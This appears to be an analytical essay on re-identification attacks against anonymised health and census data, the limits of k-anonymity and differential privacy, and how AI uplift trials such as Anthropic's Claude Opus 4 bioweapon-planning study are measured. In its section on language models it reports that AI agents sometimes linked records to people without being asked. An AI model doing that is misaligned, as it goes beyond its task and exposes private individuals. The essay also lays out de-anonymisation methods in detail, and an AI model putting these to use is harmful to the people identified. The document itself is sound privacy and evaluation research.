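In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney (2015) paid $50 for Washington State's file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. The file included each patient's five-digit ZIP code, gender and age in months, along with the hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. She took names from news stories about people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents, and found 81 whose stays should have been in the file. She got birth dates and ZIP codes from an online records service. A simple program matched 35 of the 81, or 43 per cent, to exactly one hospital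 stay. Ten of those 35 records contained potentially sensitive details, such as venereal disease or drug dependency.

A reporter chose 14 of the 35 matches to follow up and reached eight of the patients. All eight matches were correct. Sweeney's summary overstates this result by saying that a third party verified all the matches. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true accuracy could be as low as about 69 per cent, since at that rate eight matches would all be correct about 5 per cent of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The attack required little skill. A temporary worker with no technical training found the right record in five harder cases within two working days.

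HIPAA did not cover the Washington file, because it does not apply to states when they collect and distribute hospital data. Only three of the 33 states that shared such files protected them as strictly as HIPAA requires. No expert had certified the Washington file, and it included the month of discharge, the patient's age in months and the full ZIP code, all of which Safe Harbor would have ruled out. The attack was therefore good evidence against Washington's rules, which the state tightened afterwards, but it did not test HIPAA's.

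Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, came closer to testing them. They repeated the attack in Maine and Vermont, which also set their own rules, and reported unique matches for 69 of 244 people in Maine and 16 of 47 in Vermont. (Their step-by-step counts for Maine add up to only 61.) They then removed further details to bring both files to the Safe Harbor level and tried again. Eight people in Maine (3.3 per cent) and five in Vermont (10.6 per cent) still matched a single record. Safe Harbor leaves diagnoses in place, so an attacker who has read about a particular injury can look for its code.

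These results are less certain than those from Washington. Yoo and colleagues did not contact any patients and assumed that their matches were as accurate as Sweeney's. Their redacted Maine file also kept the home town of patients from seven cities with more than 20,000 residents. Safe Harbor allows an exception for populations of that size only for three-digit ZIP areas, so some of the eight matches in Maine might not have been possible under the actual rule.

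*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* reports a higher success rate in records from an environmental health study. The researchers correctly named 8 of 32 participants (25 per cent) from one community, using data at the Safe Harbor level that included the exact year of birth. They could do so because the study had also recorded features of the participants' homes, which are not among the eighteen items that Safe Harbor prohibits.

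### The Australian health claims

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published online the medical and prescription claims of a random tenth of the population, some going back to 1984. The department had replaced patients' and doctors' numbers with codes. It gave only each patient's year of birth and one of four broad regions, shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks, and removed rare items.

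In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) first worked out how to reverse the code that hid the doctors' numbers. The department took the file down the day it heard about this, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. The researchers then showed that they could find patients without breaking any code. They collected public facts about well-known people, such as the birth dates of politicians' children and the dates of footballers' operations, and turned them into 43 queries. Seven of the queries each returned a single record.

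The only matching record in a one-tenth sample may belong to a stranger who shares the same facts. One would expect about four of the 43 people to be in the file, and Culnane and colleagues judge that three or four of their seven matches are probably right. In one case, they knew when doctors had diagnosed an Australian senator with tuberculosis, and they found a man of the right age who had taken the test at the right time. They were fairly confident because the disease is so rare in Australia, but separate national statistics showed four such tests in that state, age range and period, and the match turned out to be false.

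People who were not celebrities were also at risk. More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Culnane and colleagues calculated that more than 9,000 would still have been unique even if the department had shifted dates by up to 90 days, a change that would have spoiled the data for many studies of pregnancy.

The test in Australian privacy law is whether a person is "reasonably identifiable". The national regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2018), decided that the patients were not. It reasoned that an attacker would need to know unusual facts or a very full medical history, and would then struggle to confirm the match. Yet it accepted in a footnote that the researchers had probably re-identified a small number of people, so under its reading of the law someone can be identified without having been reasonably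 identifiable. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) criticises the finding, noting that several patients were confidently re-identified.

The OAIC was much harsher about how the department had made its decision. The department said it had applied the motivated intruder test, which asks whether a reasonably competent and motivated person without specialist skills could identify anyone. But it had relied on a 2013 review of an earlier prescription dataset, which only approved researchers could use under strict conditions. It sought no other outside advice on its methods and could not produce a documented decision to publish. So this release had no expert certification either. The OAIC found that the department had breached the privacy law in preparing it.

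### Commissioned attacks that found little

In its fuller form, a motivated intruder test is a commissioned attempt to re-identify people in a protected dataset. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test of a clinical report prepared to the 0.09 limit. The report covered a trial of eye drops for diabetic patients having cataract surgery. Privacy Analytics, a Canadian firm, generalised or deleted details until the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk was at most 0.09. A separate firm, Good Research, then tried to name the 500 patients who lived in the United States.

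The attackers examined death records, social media, voter lists, hospital discharge records and freedom-of-information requests, and found six candidate matches. On a confidence scale from 1 to 5, they gave four candidates a 1 (less than 20 per cent sure) and two a 2 (20 to 39 per cent). The search took 145 hours, or 24.2 hours per candidate. The drug company did not know the patients' names, so it could not check the matches directly.

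If the attackers' confidence scores are accurate, the expected number of correct matches among the six candidates is between 0.4 and 1.5. A risk of 0.09 for each of 500 patients would allow up to 45. The gap is wide because the 0.09 figure is calculated for an attacker who already knows every quasi-identifier, while these attackers had to find them. The result is reassuring about the release, but nobody tested a version of the same report held to 0.2, which might have resisted the same search just as well.

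The five patients who died during the trial also seem to have been more exposed than the figure for all 500 would indicate, since four of the six candidates came from death records. Branson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their attackers bought no commercial data and broke no laws, whereas a criminal might do both. The trial concerned a common condition and an unusually skilled team anonymised the report, so a less experienced team's report on a rare disease could protect patients less well.

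The people who judged the result also had an interest in it. The paper had authors from Privacy Analytics, Good Research and Novartis, a division of which had sponsored the trial. Khaled El Emam, another author, founded Privacy Analytics. The attackers worked separately from the anonymisers and gave them only summary results, which reduces the concern but does not remove it.

An earlier test by Kwok, Lafky and colleagues produced the most widely cited figure in favour of the standards. They compared 15,000 hospital admission records that met the Safe Harbor standard with a marketing dataset of 30,000 records. They found 20 apparent matches, of which two were correct, a success rate of 2/15,000, or 0.00013. Sweeney objects that the test merely repeated her earlier attack on Governor Weld's record, using data redacted under rules meant to prevent that attack. The results from Maine and Vermont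 suggest that someone using diagnoses and newspaper stories might have identified more patients.

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) gave the 0.00013 figure much of its influence with *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified people. On average the attackers re-identified 26 per cent of the records, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 48 per cent. Only two of the 14 datasets met an existing standard, and of those two, only the one that Kwok and Lafky's team attacked contained health data.

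El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". Others have used the review less cautiously. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites the same single test as evidence that the risk was very low. The review's original list of competing interests omitted that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later added this in *Correction*.

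### What counts as a failure

None of these attacks was on data released under a formal HIPAA expert determination. Some came close in different ways, as the table shows.

| Data | Standard applied | Expert involvement | Targets | Matches | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdX students | FERPA, k = 5 | Specialists oversaw the release | 135 students | 3 | None |
| Washington hospitals | State rules | No certification | 81 people in the news | 35 | 8 of the 8 reached |
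| Maine hospitals | State rules | No certification | 244 people in the news | 69 | None |
| Vermont hospitals | State rules | No certification | 47 people in the news | 16 | None |
| Australian claims | "Reasonably identifiable" | No certification | 43 queries | 7 | None |
| Kwok and Lafky's hospital | Safe Harbor | None required | 15,000 records | 20 | 2 |
| Eye-drop trial | Limit of 0.09 | Specialist firm | 500 patients | 6 | None |

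El Emam and colleagues would exclude most of the successful attacks, because they count data as defensibly de-identified only if it meets one of the two HIPAA standards. They also count a match only if someone has verified it. Both rules are reasonable for a review of whether the standards work. An attack on a badly protected file is not evidence that the standards fail, and a unique record can still be matched to the wrong person, as the senator's was.

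The rules also make it very hard for any attack to count. Verifying an attack usually requires contacting the person, which Cohen's ethics board did not allow. If defenders treat every successful attack as proof that the experts made a mistake, no attack can count against the standard. Cohen offers the EdX release as the missing counterexample, because statistical experts followed the relevant law and students were still exposed. A defender can answer that the experts overlooked certificates and published a file that was not even 5-anonymous by their own criteria.

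I expect both sides to agree that such mistakes matter, because people who release data rely on the process as carried out in practice.

Privacy mistakes are common even where specialists check for them. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* (Maritsch, Cil and colleagues, 2022) describes a review at the drug company Takeda, which used the 0.09 limit to check 530 publications before release. The reviewers required changes to 67. Many of the changes concerned only the wording of data-sharing statements, but eight manuscripts contained participants' identification numbers.

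Part of the dispute is about what meeting a standard is supposed to guarantee. If one correctly named person counts as a failure, then Washington's release failed and EdX's almost certainly did. Almost any large release will fail that test once enough people have attacked it. But a limit of 0.09 or 0.2 allows for some correct matches.

Judging a release by its rate of re-identification avoids that problem, but the rate depends on the denominator. El Emam and colleagues divide the number of correct matches by the size of the whole database. By that measure, Sweeney's 35 matches in Washington give a rate of 35/648,384, or about 0.00005, which is less than half the rate in the test that defenders cite as evidence of safety. Yet anyone in Washington whose accident had been in the newspaper had about a 43 per cent chance of being re-identified. The European regulators' draft rule requires the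 risk to be insignificant for every person, so the relevant figure under that rule would be the 43 per cent, which describes the people about whom an outsider already knows something.

A release can also fail because the expert assumed the wrong attacker, even if no one has been identified yet. The EdX team did not consider an employer reading LinkedIn, and Safe Harbor does not account for someone who has read about a particular injury. This test is the most useful one for a publisher because it identifies the assumption that needs to change and can be applied before anyone is harmed. It is also the hardest to settle, since critics can always imagine an attacker who knows one more fact. Evidence that real people have the information, such as Cohen's LinkedIn searches, keeps the argument from becoming purely hypothetical.

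### Language models as attackers

Recent work with language models changes what an expert can assume about an attacker's skill and patience. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, in some cases identifying the person interviewed.

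Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also re-identified participants in these interviews, as well as pseudonymous users of the discussion site Hacker News. They report high precision, meaning that most of the names their system proposed were correct, and estimate that the same work would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Earlier attacks mostly needed tables with matching columns, but this one works on ordinary text.

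Netflix once published its customers' film ratings without their names, and researchers showed in 2008 that they could identify some customers from reviews on a public film site. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on versions of this task. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, against 56.0 per cent for a classical matching method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked records to people when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

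None of these studies attacked data held to the 0.09 limit or certified by a HIPAA expert, so they do not show that such data are now unsafe. Interview transcripts are much harder to protect than a table, because any sentence may contain a clue. But the results weaken two reasons for trusting the older tests. A motivated intruder who lacks specialist skills can now use a model that has them, and a search that takes 24 hours per candidate is less of an obstacle when software does it. Repeating the eye-drop test with such agents would show how much its reassuring result depended on the effort required of a person. Publishers cannot recall older releases, and anyone who kept a copy of the 2016 Australian file can search it again with today's tools.

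## Why a release can meet its limit and still reveal people

A release could still expose people even if an expert listed every fact that outsiders might know, put every record in a large enough group and recounted the groups in the finished file. The fault would then lie in k-anonymity itself and in the 1/k risk that experts calculate from it. Both depend only on the layout of a single file, not on how the publisher made it, what other organisations have published, or what a reader can work out from it.

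The 1/k figure is the chance of picking a person's record out of a group, but an outsider may learn something private without knowing which record is the person's. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an invented hospital table in which the only four patients in their thirties all have cancer. Each has a re-identification risk of 0.25, yet anyone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour is in the table learns for certain that the neighbour has cancer. Refinements of k-anonymity such as l-diversity address this by requiring a mix of diagnoses in every group, but they do not address the faults below.

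### Downcoding

A publisher who wants useful data will generalise values no more than the limit requires. Cohen showed that this minimal generalisation can itself reveal the original values. In the smallest example, a publisher wants four records to be 2-anonymous and treats both attributes as quasi-identifiers.

| Person | Old | Rich | Old, as published | Rich, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
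| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hidden |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

In the published columns, the first row matches the third and the second matches the fourth, so the file is 2-anonymous. But suppose a reader knows that the publisher hid only what was necessary. If persons 1 and 3 had both been rich, or both not rich, the publisher could have printed that value and their rows would still have matched. So one of them is rich and the other is not. The reader can then write out all four original records, and one of them, the old and rich person, is unique. There is little more to learn about that person when the file has only two attributes, but if it had forty, an outsider could use a few known facts to find all the rest.

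Cohen calls this downcoding, because the attacker moves generalised values back down to more detailed ones. The theorem covers anonymisation methods that are both hierarchical and minimal. A hierarchical method replaces values according to a fixed ladder, such as city, state, country. A method is minimal if moving any published value down the ladder would break k-anonymity. Cohen proved that for every k there are data and a ladder for which every such method is open to downcoding. The number of attributes has to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of records. The attacker then recovers detail in a fixed share of the records, on at least three-eighths of the attributes in each, and the chance of failure becomes negligible as the file grows.

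The proof uses data that fall into clusters. In a cluster of ten similar patients, for example, nine might have typical values for every attribute while the tenth has unusual values for about half of them. To make the ten rows identical, the publisher has to widen the published range for each attribute where the tenth patient is unusual, and a minimal method widens no others. The pattern of wide and narrow ranges therefore shows which of the tenth patient's attributes are unusual. With forty attributes there are 2^40 possible patterns, about a trillion, so this one almost certainly fits nobody else.

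The attack works even if the expert has treated every attribute as a quasi-identifier, so classifying more attributes this way does not prevent it. Using l-diversity does not prevent it either, because l-diversity reduces to k-anonymity when every attribute is a quasi-identifier.

Cohen built the data and the ladder to make the attack succeed, and real hospital files may look different. But Cohen argues that even a contrived counterexample proves that the protection rests on an unstated assumption about the data. Cohen also argues that the clustered data are not so strange, since an analyst with very many attributes might well sort the records into clusters of about k and build the ladder around them.

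The first answer is stronger. Cohen did not try the attack on the output of real anonymisation software, and knew of no free package that guarantees minimality, so the theorem is not evidence that any particular file leaks. But it does mean that k = 11 does not establish that a file is safe, because protection also depends on the shape of the data, which k does not measure.

### Two releases that are unsafe together

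In Ganta and colleagues' main example, two hospitals in the same city each publish anonymised discharge records without knowing about the other's. Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012, and has recently been to both.

| Release | Group that includes Alice | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, k = 4 | Under 30, ZIP code beginning 130 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
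| Second hospital, k = 6 | Under 35, ZIP code beginning 130 | AIDS, tuberculosis, tuberculosis, flu, cancer, cancer |

Alice's employer knows her age, her address and that she visited both hospitals. If she went to both for the same illness, it must be AIDS, the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. AIDS appears once in each group, so the employer has also found her row in both files. Her calculated risk was 1/4 in one release and 1/6 in the other, but it is 1 when the two are combined.

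Neither hospital made a mistake. An expert under HIPAA would have to consider a file that another hospital had already published, but cannot consider one that will appear next year. There is also no rule for combining the two values of k. Two releases with k = 5 might leave Alice among five candidates or expose her completely, depending on which diagnoses overlap. Protection of the EdX file failed in a similar way, because the team had protected its attributes in separate groups.

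Ganta and colleagues tried the attack on two census databases and found that l-diversity and other refinements were vulnerable too. They do not call this a flaw in the methods, which were not designed for independent releases about the same people. That is fair, but such releases can occur when people go to more than one hospital.

### Further handling of the output

Once a file is public, anyone can sort it, merge it or run a program on it. A sound measure of risk should therefore not rise when someone processes the file without access to the original data. If it can rise, the figure calculated at release applies only to readers who don't process the file. Downcoding is this kind of processing, because all it needs from the publisher is the published file and the rules used to make it.

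k-anonymity can also fail through ordinary editing, as it did when the EdX team deleted rows from groups that had been large enough. Cohen regards this second problem as a weakness in the definition more than a loss of privacy. Someone who deletes rows from a public file learns nothing new about the people in the rows that remain. But a measure that changes when nobody has learned anything is a poor guide to what people can learn.

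### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006, starts from the method that produces the output instead of the layout of the output. The method must involve some randomness. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. A method M is ε-differentially private if

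Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss parameter. When ε is zero, the records have no effect on how likely any result is, so the output is useless. As ε rises, the publisher can add less noise and the statistics become more accurate.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have AIDS. One patient's record can change the count by at most 1. The hospital can satisfy the definition by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The number's average size, ignoring its sign, is 1/ε, so the published count is off by about one patient on average with an epsilon of 1, and by about ten with an epsilon of 0.1.

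Epsilon also limits how much an outsider can learn from one person's record, a result that *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) traces to Abowd and Vilhuber. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Alice has AIDS, or odds of 1 to 99. With an epsilon of 1, her record can multiply those odds by at most e, or 2.72. The new odds are then at most 2.72 to 99, which is a probability of 2.7 per cent.

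When two releases cover the same people, their factors multiply, so their epsilons add. If Alice's two hospitals each publish with an epsilon of 0.5, the combined factor is e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1, and the employer still cannot get above 2.7 per cent. This holds even if neither hospital sees the other's file. The protection eventually runs out, since a hundred such releases would have a total epsilon of 50, but a publisher can keep count and stop. Further processing of a release cannot raise its epsilon, because any result a reader computes corresponds to some set of original outputs, and the inequality already covers every such set.

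The bound applies only to what Alice's own record adds. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, illustrate this with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of residents identified as white in 2020. Anyone can guess that a resident is white with 96.7 per cent confidence, even if that resident never answered the census. Differential privacy does not prevent such guesses, and a statistical agency could prevent them only by publishing nothing.

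So differential privacy fixes the mathematical faults, but someone still has to choose epsilon, as the US Census Bureau did for the whole country.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many for single blocks. It protected people's privacy mainly by swapping some households between locations before it produced the tables. It assumed that combining people's responses into tables would hide individuals, so it applied looser rules to tables than to individual records. Abowd and colleagues, all Bureau employees or contractors at the time, tested that assumption by trying to reconstruct individual records from the tables.

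In one South Dakota block with a single resident, a few tables are enough to reconstruct that person's record. One gives race, another gives sex and age band, and a third gives ethnicity. Together they describe a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published count as an equation and had software search for a set of records that satisfied all of them. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. With ages grouped into 38 bands, exactly one set of records fitted in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider could confirm this without any confidential data.

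These records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases the Bureau had bought around 2010. They then used the match to assign a race and ethnicity to each named person.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected to an earlier account of this work. They simulated how many matches would occur at random and found that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches. They compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

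The Bureau's later figures support them on the national totals. The attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 166.1 million people and was correct for 68.5 million, or 41.2 per cent. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block, without any reconstruction, would have been correct for 76.3 million, or 45.9 per cent.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the totals are the wrong test, because guessing the majority works only for people who belong to it. They looked at people who differed from the majority in their block, were the only ones there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

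| Method | Correct, of the people for whom it gave an answer |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 95.4% |
| Guess the block's majority | 3.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 20.9% |

The majority guess is almost bound to fail here because the researchers chose people outside the majority. The proportional guess is a fairer control, and the attack still did more than four times as well as that. Its accuracy must come from these people's own census answers, because without them the tables would have held no matching record. The attack was right about fewer people than the paper's headline figure of 3.4 million. It was right about some 560,000 when it used the purchased data, and about 2.3 million when it had perfect knowledge of everyone's address, sex and age. Even then, it found no match for many of the rest.

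Two other objections concern the reconstruction itself. Ruggles argues that an investigator who learned that most of the reconstructed data are wrong would give up. But the error rate depends on how age is compared. The reconstructed records match the real ones 46.6 per cent of the time when age must be exact, and 91.9 per cent when it need only fall in the same band. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so a match based on one of them means little. Abowd and colleagues calculated that, on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, at most 20.1 per cent of records could differ between one reconstruction and another, and that none could in the blocks of the 97 million.

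The Bureau is more convincing than its critics about people who stand out from their neighbours, but the critics were right that the early totals proved little. The harm is less clear than the accuracy, because the experiment recovered only race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues say a similar attack could show whether a couple is same-sex or a child is adopted, but they did not carry one out.

### How the Bureau chose epsilon for 2020

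For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with noise under differential privacy. According to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, a committee of only senior career executives would choose epsilon. The values the committee chose rose steeply.

| Stage | Persons | Housing | Total epsilon | Largest factor by which odds could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test releases, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
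| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 199,000 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million |

The last column is e raised to the total. It is only approximate for the later rows, because the Bureau moved to a related definition, and the equivalent epsilon bound has a tiny probability of failing. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out that definition. The total covers all the statistics in the release together, so the factor for any one of them is smaller.

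The Bureau had deliberately tuned its first test releases for privacy. *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (Census Bureau, 2021) describes more than 600 trial runs before the April value of epsilon, which met the accuracy criteria for drawing electoral districts. At that value, county populations were off by an average of five people. Data users asked for more accuracy on race, towns and tribal areas, and the committee raised epsilon again. All the reasons the Census Bureau (2021) gave for the final increase concern accuracy. It refused a request for nearly perfect block-level figures and said the settings "strike the best balance" between detail and privacy. Although it had measurable targets for accuracy, it announced none for how much risk a resident should bear.

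Ruggles, who had opposed the change, now said that the protection was too weak. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he told reporters, according to News Center Maine. The arithmetic supports him, because the guarantee rules out very little. If an outsider started with a one-in-a-million suspicion about someone, the guarantee would allow the odds to rise by a factor of 330 million, to 330 to 1, a probability of 99.7 per cent.

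In practice the system protected people far better than the guarantee requires. Abowd and colleagues ran it on the 2010 data, using the settings for a later, more detailed 2020 release, and repeated their attack. For the people who stood out most, accuracy fell from 95.4 to 21.7 per cent, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's mix. Swapping half of all households would have left accuracy at 76.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the system, but it comes from one attack by the Bureau's own researchers. Anyone who relies on it is trusting an attack test, as with the eye-drop trial, rather than the mathematical bound.

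The committee no longer controls that choice. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports an order that bans the Bureau from using noise to protect privacy in its statistics. Bureau officials conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The older alternative is to withhold small counts. Abowd and colleagues found that the 1980 rules for withholding them would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level redistricting tables in 2010.

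### Properties of a sound measure

Cohen names three properties that a worthwhile measure of privacy should have, and Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, propose a longer list. The ones that matter most for setting a limit are these:

- **It holds whatever the data look like.** Otherwise the same number can mean safety in one file and exposure in another.
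- **It survives further processing.** Otherwise a reader can push a release over the limit after publication.
- **It adds up across releases.** Otherwise every release can pass while their total effect has no limit.
- **It holds when the method is public.** The Bureau kept its 2010 swapping rules secret, so outsiders could not check them. It published the code for 2020.
- **It covers every kind of output.** In 2010 the Bureau released individual records only as a 10 per cent sample, for areas of at least 100,000 people, while its tables gave away much the same information block by block.
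- **It counts what a person's own data add.** Otherwise a true fact about a whole county looks like a breach.

The 1/k risk lacks the first three properties, and differential privacy has all six. The list favours the method the Bureau had adopted, which is unsurprising because most of Jarmin's co-authors worked there, but Cohen arrived at the first three properties independently. Jarmin and colleagues concede that no measure can have every desirable property. Researchers would like data they could use to answer any question accurately, including questions nobody has thought of yet, but such data would let someone reconstruct the original records.

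None of these properties determines what the limit should be. The mathematical guarantee holds at an epsilon of 19.61 just as it does at an epsilon of 1, but only the smaller value would stop Alice's employer from becoming nearly certain of her diagnosis.

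## What uplift is and how it is measured

Uplift is measured by comparing a person's results with and without an AI model, much as differential privacy is defined by comparing two cases. Researchers can't observe both results for the same person, because the first attempt at a task teaches the person something that can affect the second. They therefore compare two groups, one with the model and one without. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign people to these groups at random. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in results is then probably due to the model.

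### What an uplift figure has to specify

An uplift figure applies only to a particular kind of person, task, model and baseline. A model that brings a history student up to the level of a biology student may add nothing for a professor of virology. The same model may help people write a plan but not carry it out. A description of the model includes its version, the tools attached to it, and whether its safeguards were on. The baseline is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use, which could be no tools, internet search, or earlier AI models.

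Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these studies, collects several definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute reserved the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants. Two developers could therefore both report "little uplift" after measuring different things. Many capability thresholds are also ambiguous, because they refer to increasing human abilities without specifying whether the human already has an AI model.

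### Ratios, differences and odds

Suppose that 1 per cent of novices can complete a task using internet search and 3 per cent can complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is threefold, or two percentage points. These two measures can rank the same results differently.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 3.1 |
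| 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 points | 3.5 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 9 points | 11 |

The difference gives the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people tried, the model in the first row would add 20 successes and the model in the second would add 300, although the first has the higher ratio. A developer that limits only the ratio would therefore stop the first model and release the second.

The ratio is still useful when the trial is much easier than the real task. People in a well-equipped laboratory may succeed 30 per cent of the time, whereas someone working in secret might succeed 1 per cent of the time. A 30-point gain in the laboratory is a poor guide to how much the second person would gain, but a doubling of the success rate might apply to both. Nobody has tested this assumption for the tasks that matter most.

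The ratio also has a maximum, because no group can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. If the comparison group succeeds half the time, even a perfect model cannot produce more than a twofold uplift. A very capable model can therefore look harmless when it is tested on an easy task.

The odds ratio in the last column causes the most confusion. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio, which many statistical models give, is how much a treatment multiplies those odds. It is close to the ordinary ratio for rare events but can be far larger for common ones, as the bottom row shows.

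### A baseline that keeps moving

Internet search used to be an obvious way to represent life without AI. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to remove the summaries. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of people reproducing the results of scientific papers, participants in the comparison group had to add a command to every Google query to switch them off. Other researchers block AI tools on the network. These precautions keep AI out of the comparison group, but the group then no longer resembles ordinary internet users.

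A developer could instead compare its new model with existing ones, as assessments of marginal risk do. But each comparison can show only a small increase while the total keeps growing. If each new model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.3 over the previous one, four releases raise it by a factor of 1.3^4, or nearly 3. The same thing happened to Alice when two hospitals published separate files, each of which was acceptable by itself.

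A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's governance framework uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those available in 2023, the year it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy. But a trial run now cannot recreate the conditions of 2023. Anthropic's comparison groups work without AI tools but use the current internet, which has gained new tutorials and AI-written text since 2023. Many participants have also spent years learning with chatbots. The comparison group may therefore do better than people in 2023 would have done, which would make the measured uplift too small.

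### The trial for Claude Opus 4

Few developers have put a number on how much uplift they would accept. Fewer still have tested it on people. When the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025, its table listed a human trial of bioweapons uplift only for Anthropic. (OpenAI and RAND had both run text-based studies in 2024, on models that are now obsolete.)

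Anthropic described the trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the main steps.

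| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic believed that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. It left ratios between 2.8 and 5 to judgment.

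It attributed both limits to a "threat analysis" but did not publish the calculation in the card. It said there that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It also considered a written plan a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which would require materials, persistence and practical skill, but it applied similar limits to the written plans to be conservative. The 2.8 limit was apparently derived from harm, though outsiders cannot check how. By contrast, the 0.09 limit in disclosure control has a public history but no derivation from harm.

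No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5. The internet group averaged 25 per cent, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. The limit of 80 points for "raw uplift" was also unreachable if that means the difference between the two scores, because the largest possible difference was 75 points. An internet score of 20 per cent and an assisted score of 100 per cent would give both a ratio of 5 and a difference of 80 points, which may be why Anthropic paired the two figures. The lower limit was attainable, at an average assisted score of about 70 per cent.

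The ratio also compares marks, not chances of success. Every participant in every group had at least one critical failure, so if Deloitte had counted only plans without one, both counts would have been zero and the ratio undefined.

Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a dangerous level of help, and released the model under the stricter safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3. The statistics support this caution, although Anthropic does not explain what its plus-or-minus figures represent. If they are standard deviations among about nine participants per group, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are already 95 per cent margins of error, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the limit.

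### What groups of ten can show

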